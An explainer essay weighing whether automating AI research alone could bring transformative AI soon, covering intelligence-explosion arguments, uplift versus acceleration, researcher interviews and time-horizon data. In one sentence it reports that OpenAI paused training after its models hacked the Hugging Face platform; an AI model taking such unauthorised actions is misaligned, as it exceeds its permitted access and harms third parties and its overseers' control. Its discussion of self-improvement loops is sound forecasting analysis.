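# Is automating AI research enough for short AI timelines?

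## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that goes into making better AI models. Companies and forecasters often call this work "AI R&D". Some forecasters believe that automating this one field is enough to bring transformative AI within a few years. Transformative AI would change society and the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. On this view, AI systems only have to take over enough of AI research, above all coding, for better models to arrive sooner. Those models would then learn to do other work, such as law, nursing and building houses.

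Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, told 80,000 Hours that the companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster. On 30 November 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an introduction to the subject, *Technical primer*. AISI says that AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention, however fast the work goes. AISI considers the speed uncertain and sees reasons for progress to slow down as well as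 to speed up.

### How a frontier model is made, and by whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. In pretraining, its developers run a very large body of text through a neural network, and a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters until the network captures the patterns in the text. The web explainer *Understanding AI* compares the parameters to knobs, of which even a small model has billions. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, such as coding tasks with automatic tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

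Both stages depend on much other work. Staff collect and clean data, generate synthetic data, and build the environments used for reinforcement learning. They maintain the software that keeps large clusters of chips running, and they evaluate each model's abilities and safety. Before a long training run, which can take three months or more, they test ideas in experiments, usually on a smaller scale. The computing power for these experiments is called experiment compute, and it uses chips that could otherwise go to final training runs or to serving paying users.

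Research scientists and research engineers do most of the work of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the two jobs. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The jobs overlap, and Toner and colleagues concede that nobody has good data on how the work divides. Their best evidence is a small qualitative study with six kinds of task. They assign creating hypotheses and designing experiments mainly to scientists, running experiments and analysing results mainly to engineers, and communication and studying other people's work to both.

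The argument depends heavily on this division of labour between engineers and scientists. AI systems help most with engineering, so if engineering makes up most of AI research, then most of AI research is within reach of automation. Dean Ball makes that assumption explicit in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he asks readers to accept that much of the work reduces to software engineering. Most of the argument's problems concern the scientists' share of the work.

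### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. AI systems can take over AI research before they can take over most other work.
2. Taking it over requires less than general human-level ability.
3. Once AI systems do the parts they can do, coding above all, research as a whole goes faster.
4. Research taste, compute and slow experiments do not cancel the speed-up. (Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at reading their results.)
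5. Faster research then supplies the capabilities that AI still lacks.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. Premise 1 is only about order, so it could be true even if AI research were automated just a few months before everything else, which might happen if it requires nearly every human intellectual ability. Premise 2 adds that the gap is long enough to be useful. Premise 5 extends the argument beyond the laboratory, and is easy to overlook because "better AI" sounds as though it already includes whatever is missing. Ball has no doubt that automation is coming, but allows that it may only speed up progress within the current paradigm, and that this might matter less than many in the industry believe.

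A reader can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If they give each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. This illustration is slightly unfair, since most of the premises are matters of degree. Still, people who disagree about the conclusion may be disagreeing about different premises. Toner and colleagues found something similar at their workshop, where participants with opposing forecasts also held different assumptions about how AI research works. They warn that, for this reason, new data may not settle the dispute.

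### Automation, uplift and acceleration

Premises 3 and 4 involve three quantities that people often confuse in public discussion. Automation is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems do by themselves. Uplift is how many times as much work a person or team gets done with AI as without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before, or than they would without AI's help.

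A hypothetical laboratory shows how much automation, uplift and acceleration can differ. Suppose each of its research projects consists of ten one-day tasks done in sequence. Six are coding, and the other four are spent choosing an experiment, running it and reading the results. If an AI system can do all six coding tasks in one day, unaided, automation is 60%. A project then takes five days instead of ten, so the team's uplift is 2, though an engineer who looked only at the coding would report 6. Now suppose that these projects account for half of the yearly improvement in the laboratory's models, and that the other half comes from ever larger training runs, which keep growing at their old pace. If twice as many projects yield twice as much improvement, the first half doubles and the second stays the same, so the models improve 1.5 times as fast, which is an acceleration of 1.5.

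In these terms, premise 3 holds that automation produces uplift for the whole laboratory as well as for individual engineers. Premise 4 holds that enough of that uplift becomes acceleration. Real figures show a similar gap between uplift and acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports figures from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while the company's index of benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before.

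Any figure for acceleration needs a baseline. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, and METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) lists its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI's part in the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

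This debate often refers to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI uses a success rate of 80% for its cybersecurity tasks. A model with a four-hour time horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in four hours. AISI cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

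### A modest version and a strong version

In the modest version of the argument, AI gives research a one-off speed-up, so transformative AI arrives sooner. How much sooner depends on how much research remains. If transformative AI is ten years away at the old pace, laboratories working at double speed get there in five. If it is forty years away, they need twenty. The modest version therefore depends on a separate forecast of how much research remains, and it produces short timelines only for people who already thought that amount was fairly small.

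In the strong version of the argument, AI-driven progress becomes a self-sustaining loop that keeps accelerating even if compute stays fixed. Forecasters also call this a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, describe how the loop would work. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems that enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better chips by years.

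Both versions use all five premises, but in different ways. The modest version needs premises 1 and 2 to hold only for a large part of AI research, such as the coding, and people can go on choosing the direction. It then depends mostly on premise 3, because people still do so much of the work. Premise 4 can partly fail, because if scarce compute removes half the gain, the other half still brings dates forward. Premise 5 has to hold in either version, since a very fast laboratory would transform little if its models never learned to do much outside it.

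The strong version needs premises 1 and 2 to cover nearly the whole job, including research taste, because any people still involved would limit the pace. This makes premise 2 harder to believe. Premise 3 matters mainly before full automation, since afterwards no human work remains to slow down the rest. Premise 4 has to hold round after round without extra compute. The argument also needs a condition that isn't on the list, which is that each improvement must add more to AI's research ability than to the difficulty of finding the next one. Popular accounts tend to skip this condition. For instance, Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* describes an AI that becomes 10% faster at making itself smarter when it becomes 10% smarter, which assumes that the next discovery is no harder than the last.

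Ball, who has since joined OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, draws a related distinction in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. He calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped smiths make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. Recursion is strong when a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, which as far as he knows has never happened. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion in the laboratories' disclosures and almost none of strong recursion. His distinction is about how autonomous the technology is, whereas the modest and strong versions differ on whether the speed-up levels off or keeps growing. Ball thinks even weak recursion might raise frontier capabilities over the coming year or so more rapidly than anything seen so far, with people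 in charge throughout.

### From Good's machine to AI research alone

The idea predates current AI methods. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would not take long to outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described an early form of the feedback loop in 1959. Good's best-known statement of it, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth,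 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

Good's date was wrong, and he also assumed more than his argument needed. He assumed a machine that surpasses people at everything, including poetry and law, but his inference relies only on its ability to design machines. The present argument keeps that ability and drops the others, so a system good enough at AI research could start the process while still being worse than people at many other things.

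Good's machine could do all intellectual work from the outset, so he didn't need to explain where its other abilities would come from. A system that starts out good at AI research and mediocre at other things has to acquire those abilities along the way. Because the modern argument relies on premise 2, it also needs premise 5.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes the separation explicit by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working. So far, output would have fallen to nothing in every major sector, including farming, however good the tractors. AI reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when it can keep some output going without people, even if the loss is catastrophic. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the people, though people may still be better at many important subtasks. It reaches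 supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in computer chess.

She applies this scale separately to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production is the whole chain of chips, chip factories, factory equipment and power plants that makes and runs AI systems. She thought at the time that AI was close to adequacy in research but had probably not reached even that, since teams of agents left to themselves would likely get stuck within weeks.

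Forecasters often use two terms that fit on the research half of this scale. An automated coder is an AI system that can do all the coding work of a leading AI laboratory. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researchers, faster and in many copies. A laboratory with an automated coder and no people might have excellent code but no way to decide what to test with it, so it could fall short of adequacy. A superhuman AI researcher would put the laboratory at or near supremacy.

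Cotra's sequence depends on a distinction between research and production that hardly arose for Good. She expects research parity to speed up AI progress massively and to lead to research supremacy within about another year, while production still depends on people. She thinks the resulting AI systems would learn new skills, including operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making semiconductors, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough machines for it to control.

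That last stretch is premise 5 in its most ambitious form, and people who follow AI closely disagree completely about it. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could keep themselves going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. Much of their argument is about the state of humanoid robots and the tacit knowledge of people who make things.

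## Why might AI research be automated before most other work?

People who accept premise 1 point out that AI research is unusually easy to train a model on, and that the companies training the models have unusual reasons to automate it first. They rarely claim that the research itself is easy.

### Features that make work easy to automate

A research engineer works almost entirely on a computer. The inputs and outputs of the job are files, messages and measurements, so an AI agent can use the engineer's tools without needing a robot. The chips are physical, but engineers control them through software. This makes AI research much easier to automate than physical jobs, though not easier than other office work.

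A computer can also check much of the work. If an engineer rewrites a program to run faster, a test can confirm that it still gives the right output and measure how long it takes. Reinforcement learning needs this kind of score, which can be computed easily and repeatedly. Quick checks also help after training, because an agent can try twenty ways to speed up the program and keep the one that works. A nurse can't experiment with doses this way, because a wrong dose could harm the patient. But a test can only show that an experiment ran correctly, not whether it was worth running.

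Code is plentiful too. By mid-2026 the code-hosting platform GitHub was processing 275 million commits (recorded changes to code) a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Public code often comes with tests, bug reports and a history of corrections, so models can learn from how code was fixed as well as from the finished version. Few other professions publish such detailed records of their work. However, frontier laboratories keep most of their specialised knowledge private, so it is missing from the public data.

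The laboratories can partly fill that gap, because the job they want to automate is their own. They know what good work looks like, can ask a colleague to grade a model's answer, and can record their staff's code changes and failed experiments. A company trying to automate nursing would first need a hospital willing to share its records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic has already examined Slack messages and other internal documents to estimate how much of its research its model Claude does, though training on such records would be a further step.

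AI companies also gain directly from automating research, because it gives them better models as well as lower wage bills. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. But companies also need revenue, and in ten of the paper's 25 interviews, participants gave financial pressure as a reason for companies to release better models instead of keeping them for internal research. The same pressure pushes companies to build products for accountants and lawyers.

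Finally, AI companies face very few outside obstacles to automating their own research. A laboratory can put an agent to work on its own code as soon as the agent is ready, without a licence, a customer's consent or a new machine. This could change. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation in September 2026, and that President Trump rejected new rules.

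### Four jobs compared

The table applies these features to four jobs. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Feature | Research engineer | Accountant | Nurse | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital work | Nearly all | Nearly all | Mainly records | Very little |
| Automatic checks | Tests, running times, benchmark scores | Totals and reconciliations, but not judgements | Few | Circuit tests, on site |
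| Training data | Vast public code | Public rules, private accounts | Textbooks, private patient records | Manuals, little record of the handwork |
| AI developers' knowledge of the job | Expert | Some, from their own finance staff | Little | Little |
| AI developers' gain | Better models, sales | Sales | Sales | Sales, cheaper data centres |
| Outside barriers | Few | Clients, liability, licences for some work | Licences, patients' safety | Licences, building rules, physical sites |

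The research engineer's job looks likely to be automated well before the nurse's or the electrician's. It is unclear which of those two would be automated first. The nurse has more paperwork that AI could take over, but both jobs require skilled hands and physical presence.

The comparison with the accountant is much closer. The engineer has better data and fewer outside barriers, but these advantages only affect how fast training can improve a model at a job, not how good the model has to become. Reconciling a company's accounts may require much less skill than keeping a large training run going, so an AI system could learn accountancy more slowly and still be able to do that job first. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude can do, based on its success rate and the importance of each task. The occupations where Claude could do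 large parts of the job included database architects, whose work is close to software engineering, and data entry keyers, who do routine clerical work.

The ranking also changes if "AI research" means the whole field. Research scientists work on computers for the same employers as engineers, but less of their work can be checked automatically, because it can take months to find out whether a line of research was a good choice.

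### What AI researchers expected in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for an hour each and asked which parts of their own work AI would take over first. Owen worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Three of the researchers worked, or had recently worked, in large industry laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Four of the eight had helped to develop large language models.

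Their descriptions fell into the same six kinds of task that Toner and colleagues later divided between scientists and engineers. Owen split the central ones further and sorted the results by how easily AI could take them over:

- **Easier:** writing a first working version of an experiment, debugging, and monitoring training runs.
- **Unclear:** detailed planning of experiments, making existing code more efficient, and organising training across many chips.
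- **Harder:** choosing research directions and analysing results.

All eight expected engineering to be automated first, and said it takes up most of the research time. Six of them stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter a great deal but take little time.

The participants disagreed widely about the pace of automation. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected coding assistants to improve but to have only a modest effect on research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected better assistants but little full automation.

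Participants disagreed even about a single, specific task. Owen asked what would happen if AI could replace a model's attention mechanism, which relates the parts of a text to each other, with one that needs less compute, and then retrain and test the model. In a shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), he reports that one participant thought such an AI would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The second participant doubted that automating implementation would help much, because researchers learn what decisions went into an experiment by writing the code.

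The participants named five obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty. Some of the necessary knowledge is also never published in papers. One participant spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, and another had to work out a chip's design from its behaviour to write fast code for it.

### What became of those expectations

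Field and colleagues found similar expectations a year later, when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and 17 described a path from better coding to autonomous research. The sample probably leans towards believers, because the interviewers recruited seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal networks and referrals. Even within this sample, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory staff.

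The pace has been closer to what the optimists expected. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and proposed a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works autonomously. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic applied this scale to its own AI research. According to Mint, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of that research by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or 4, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5.

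Anthropic rated itself, and automation is not the same as productivity. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that AI would mostly help with easier software engineering. The two optimists' five-year forecast runs until 2029.

Neither the interviews nor Anthropic's figures can confirm premise 1, because they compare parts of AI research with each other and not with other kinds of work.

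### How progress differs between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. METR estimated how long the tasks in nine existing benchmarks take a person. For most of the benchmarks, it then fitted a curve relating a task's length to a model's chance of success, though it used a different method for Tesla's self-driving system. On METR's own software and research tasks, each doubling of length typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks.

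| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

METR put computer use about two years behind the intellectual tasks. This fits the other figures, since closing a fifty-fold gap takes between five and six doublings, or just under two years if each takes four months. The work of an accountant who spends the day clicking through several programs might therefore be automated a couple of years later than a programmer's. But some of the delay may be easy to remove. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, which a company can avoid by letting the agent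 control a program through text commands.

The results support the idea that automatic checking matters, because the results for mathematics contests and science questions, which have definite answers, are similar to those for software. They give less support to the idea that AI research is special, because AI seems to be ahead on well-defined intellectual tasks in general, and research includes many poorly defined ones.

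METR cautions that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on than real work. The benchmarks also mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR studied only one domain with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up. Software horizons have since grown much longer, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR result of at least 16 hours for one model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

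### The case that ordinary work comes first

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for nearly the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. They also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up AI progress dramatically, because research needs experiments as well as ideas.

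As part of their case, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. They estimate that private and public research together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, roughly a fifth of the growth in output per worker. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and companies capture only part of the benefit of their research.

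They may well be right about the economy as a whole, but the most valuable use of AI need not come first. A frontier lab employs only a few thousand people, according to Hyperdimensional, so it can reorganise their work much faster than a country can reorganise the work of its accountants. It may also care more about overtaking its competitors than about the average return on research.

Their argument about skills bears more directly on premise 1. Using the US Labor Department's task list for medical scientists, they judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks, and only one of the five most important, require abstract reasoning alone. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations and found that much of the work involves handling physical things or carrying out complex projects. They argue that an AI system able to do all of this could already do many routine jobs.

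Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, because AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials. Epoch AI made its own task list in 2026, partly because the Labor Department's descriptions of computing research were too vague to be useful. But much of the objection still applies without the lab work, because AI researchers have to coordinate with colleagues, operate awkward software and keep a project on course for months. AI researchers seem to share this doubt. According to Owen, surveys found wide disagreement about dates, but more agreement that AI research is among the harder occupations to automate fully.

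Erdil and Barnett's claim is about fully automating AI research. Even if they are right, AI could take over the coding early and leave the rest to people. That would be enough for the modest version of the argument, but not for the strong version, which needs AI to do nearly everything.

There is some evidence that AI's abilities grow broadly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers across over 3,000 text-based job tasks, and found little sign of abrupt gains confined to small sets of tasks. This favours Erdil and Barnett's view, though AI could still be somewhat better at AI research than at other work while improving at both.

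A researcher at Epoch AI tried a smaller comparison, using systems that newer ones have since replaced. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote an article about it, but the result had so many problems that the researcher would have preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, was given the routine chore of copying an article from Google Docs to two websites, and had trouble with the footnotes. The researcher gave AI an even chance of managing the chore by mid-2028 and the data analysis and article by late 2028 or early 2029. By those estimates, AI would manage the routine chore only several months before the research task.

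## Does automating AI research require near-general intelligence?

The argument about skills in Erdil and Barnett's Epoch AI article leads to a more serious objection. If an AI system that can do a researcher's entire job can also do most other jobs, it is already general intelligence. People would have to build it without its help, so it couldn't make general intelligence arrive sooner.

Written out, the objection has three steps.

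1. To replace AI researchers, a system must do every part of their job, including the parts that are hardest to automate.
2. A system that can do all of that can also do nearly all other work on a computer.
3. AI therefore replaces researchers at about the same time as it reaches general intelligence, and people do the research that gets it there.

Steve Newman, a co-author of Toner's workshop report, had assumed that a "superhuman AI researcher" only had to be good at what people with that job title do. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he writes that other forecasters told him the term covers everything researchers and engineers do to produce better models. Newman reasons that if such a system is close to superhuman at everything, people will have to reach that level without a superhuman researcher's help.

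Someone who accepts this can still expect general intelligence within two years, but they need another reason, such as the growth of training runs.

Planned Obsolescence quotes OpenAI's definition of general intelligence, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Wikipedia's, which requires AI to match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 had basically reached general intelligence already. Cotra disagreed, noting for example that it couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine. For the objection, AI only has to be general enough to do nearly all computer-based work as well as a skilled person.

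The answer also depends on what "replace" means. Cotra once defined full automation of AI research as the point where firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. By that definition, AI could do parts of the job badly and make up for it elsewhere, so step 1 is too strict. But a single essential task that AI couldn't do at all would eventually stop the research. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that for people with timelines of a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

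### All coding, routine research and frontier research

How general a system has to be depends on how much of AI research it takes over, and there are three thresholds to consider.

A system that reaches the all-coding threshold is an automated coder, and people still choose the experiments. *AI 2027*, which Eli Lifland co-wrote, used a harder milestone, the superhuman coder. Lifland explains in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that an automated coder only has to replace the human coders, while a superhuman coder has to be as useful as 30 copies of each of them working 30 times as fast.

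Routine research means using known methods to make better models. Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to be better with spreadsheets. Someone has to find out where the current model fails, build practice tasks with automatic checks, train the model on them, and make sure it hasn't become worse at other things. AI already helps with this. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

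Frontier research finds new methods. Past examples include the transformer, which is the design behind current language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. A future example might be a way for models to keep learning while they work.

Toner and colleagues list three broad abilities that high levels of automation will probably require: completing tasks that take people months, handling "messy" tasks with vague instructions or unclear measures of success, and learning new facts and skills along the way. The table divides these abilities slightly differently and roughly estimates how much each threshold requires.

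| Ability | All coding | Routine research | Frontier research | Value in other desk work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over weeks | High, for large software projects | High | High, often with no clear end point | High |
| Learning on the job | Moderate: the laboratory's code and tools | Moderate: recent results | Very high: the ideas are new to everyone | High |
| Judging unclear results | Low where tests exist, higher for software design | Moderate: mostly familiar measurements | Very high | Partial, since much of it is specific to a field |
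| Working with others | Moderate: unclear requests from colleagues | Moderate | Moderate, or low if every colleague is an AI system | High |

Planning probably carries over best to other work. Lifland calls it long-horizon agency, which includes making better plans and correcting errors. He points out that these skills help with many kinds of task, and at many points within one long task. A system that can keep a six-month software project on course has much of what it needs to manage an audit. Judgement carries over less well. A researcher who can see from a graph that a training run is going wrong won't necessarily spot a dangerous clause in a contract.

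All coding requires the least judgement and frontier research the most, so the objection is weakest for coding and strongest for frontier research.

### How much generality is enough?

In an exchange that Newman quotes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that a superhuman AI researcher has to be "better than humans at basically everything except vision". He then softened this from a requirement to a prediction. Given the abilities AI is likely to have, he expects such a system to be at least competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision, and better than them at the central parts of AI research. He expects full automation to reach all work at around the same time, apart from vision and physical tasks.

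Lifland gave two reasons for a similar view. A system that is superhuman at long projects in many different situations needs agency skills that should transfer well to other fields. And once AI can learn from less data than people need, it can quickly pick up the knowledge a new field requires. The second reason assumes that a system able to automate AI research would learn this efficiently. It might instead learn slowly and make up for it with millions of recorded experiments, which would not help it learn a field such as law.

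Lifland extended the argument to coding. A short programming task is easy to check, but a months-long project has many intermediate stages with no clear test of success, and its goals are often vague. Training a model for such projects may therefore be about as hard as training it for work that nobody can check automatically. He concluded that AI would not automate coding much earlier than work of that kind.

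Greenblatt's more recent forecasts make this conclusion harder to accept. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. If success at very long coding tasks brought general agency, his estimate for 2028 should probably be much higher. This is only one person's forecast, but it suggests that AI can handle very long tasks without being good at everything.

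Some forecasters take the middle position that automating routine research could help bring about general intelligence, but that automating frontier research would mean it had more or less arrived. On this view, routine research is largely a fixed set of skills, so people can train a model to do it with current methods, and that model can then train further skills into its successors. Frontier research sometimes requires developing and mastering an idea that nobody has had before, and a system that can do this can presumably master other skills too, such as accountancy.

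In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve the problem of learning from experience, which people have worked on for most of a century. This is a serious difficulty, but not a decisive one, because researchers can build systems with abilities they lack themselves. For example, the programmers of the first superhuman chess computers couldn't have beaten the world champion. Whether current methods can lead to general intelligence in this way is a separate question.

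Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that AI may not need radical new ideas to automate its own development. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he says that AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works well, scale it up, see what breaks, fix it, and scale it up again. They also run many variations of existing experiments. Ideas such as the transformer are rare. Clark concludes that even relatively uncreative AI systems could probably improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones.

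This supports the claim that routine research could be enough to sustain progress, but Clark is less sure about automating the whole field. He thinks AI may already be able to automate all of AI engineering, but that it isn't yet clear how much of the rest of the field AI can automate. Rare ideas may also matter more than their frequency suggests. Most of Owen's interviewees said this of planning and forming hypotheses.

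Clark is also discussing creativity, not breadth, and the models he has in mind can already do many other things. Toner and colleagues leave open whether the systems that automate AI research will be specialized or general. Some of their participants thought it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected such a system to need costly new data for each field.

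### A coder that can't choose projects, and a researcher that can't practise law

An AI system could meet *AI 2027*'s definition of a superhuman coder without being able to choose a project, because the definition covers implementing experiments but not coming up with them or deciding which matter most. However, Lifland and Nikola estimate in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a frontier company.

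A single large task, such as rewriting a laboratory's training software for a new kind of chip, shows why. The engineer has to decide which parts to keep, what to measure first and when to abandon a design that isn't working. These are small versions of a research leader's decisions, but they are easier because the engineer can eventually run the new software and compare it with the old.

Current systems are already quite close to this imagined coder. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, frontier models can move Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript, to another programming language in a week, but they seem to struggle to do new research from start to finish. So AI can do a lot of engineering without being able to do research well. But this doesn't show that AI can do the last few per cent of the coding, where the requests are vaguest. Greenblatt's reading of the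 milestone includes those cases, because it requires a superhuman coder to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task. Automating all coding may therefore require much more general ability than automating 95% of it.

A system that runs all of a laboratory's research but can't do a lawyer's job might only lack the training. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that companies constantly push to automate AI research, and that they don't prioritize unrelated abilities until those efforts bring diminishing returns. A system with this history might be a poor lawyer on the day it took over the laboratory's research and a good one a month later. A system that could improve that quickly would count as generally intelligent for the purposes of the objection.

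A system that only does routine AI research may well be unable to learn law readily. AI research provides scores and detailed records to learn from, whereas a lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract holds up in court, and most of the relevant files are confidential. A system that does frontier research seems much less likely to have this limitation, because if it can invent better ways for models to learn, it could use them to learn law.

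The answer also depends on what the laboratory is trying to improve. Newman points out that better models require new tests, datasets and training environments, and that a field such as health care will probably need its own experts. If the laboratory's research includes making models good at medicine and law, the system running that research will need some knowledge of both. Lifland replied that *AI 2027*'s milestones cover the work that makes AI better at AI research, and that he would treat data collection separately. On that definition, the system can be considerably less general, but making models good at medicine and law is left for later.

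Premises 2 and 5 therefore trade off against each other. A specialised AI researcher could arrive well before general intelligence, but its successors would still have to acquire most other skills. If AI research requires a generalist, premise 2 fails for full automation, but premise 5 becomes much easier to believe, because the system can already do most computer-based work. The loop could still speed up progress from there to robots and to abilities far beyond people's, but it couldn't be the reason general intelligence came early.

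### Speeding up research before full automation

AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers, and the objection is about replacing them. Suppose general intelligence requires ten more years of research at the old pace. AI makes no difference for two years, then makes research 1.5 times as fast for two years, and twice as fast after that. In the first four years, laboratories do five years' worth of research, and the remaining five years' worth takes two and a half years. General intelligence arrives after six and a half years instead of ten, even if AI can't replace the researchers until the end.

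This reply works even if Greenblatt is right that everything becomes automatable at about the same time, because partial automation makes that happen sooner. Newman accepts that there would be intermediate speed-ups. A commenter on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* also distinguishes partial from full automation. They think scaling up existing approaches could fairly soon produce AI that multiplies a laboratory's research labour by ten, while full automation would probably need different kinds of components.

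The reply supports only the modest version of the argument, and it depends on the size of the speed-up. If AI made research only 1.1 times as fast throughout, the ten years would shrink to about nine. AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up before full automation. Largely for this reason, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous models did.

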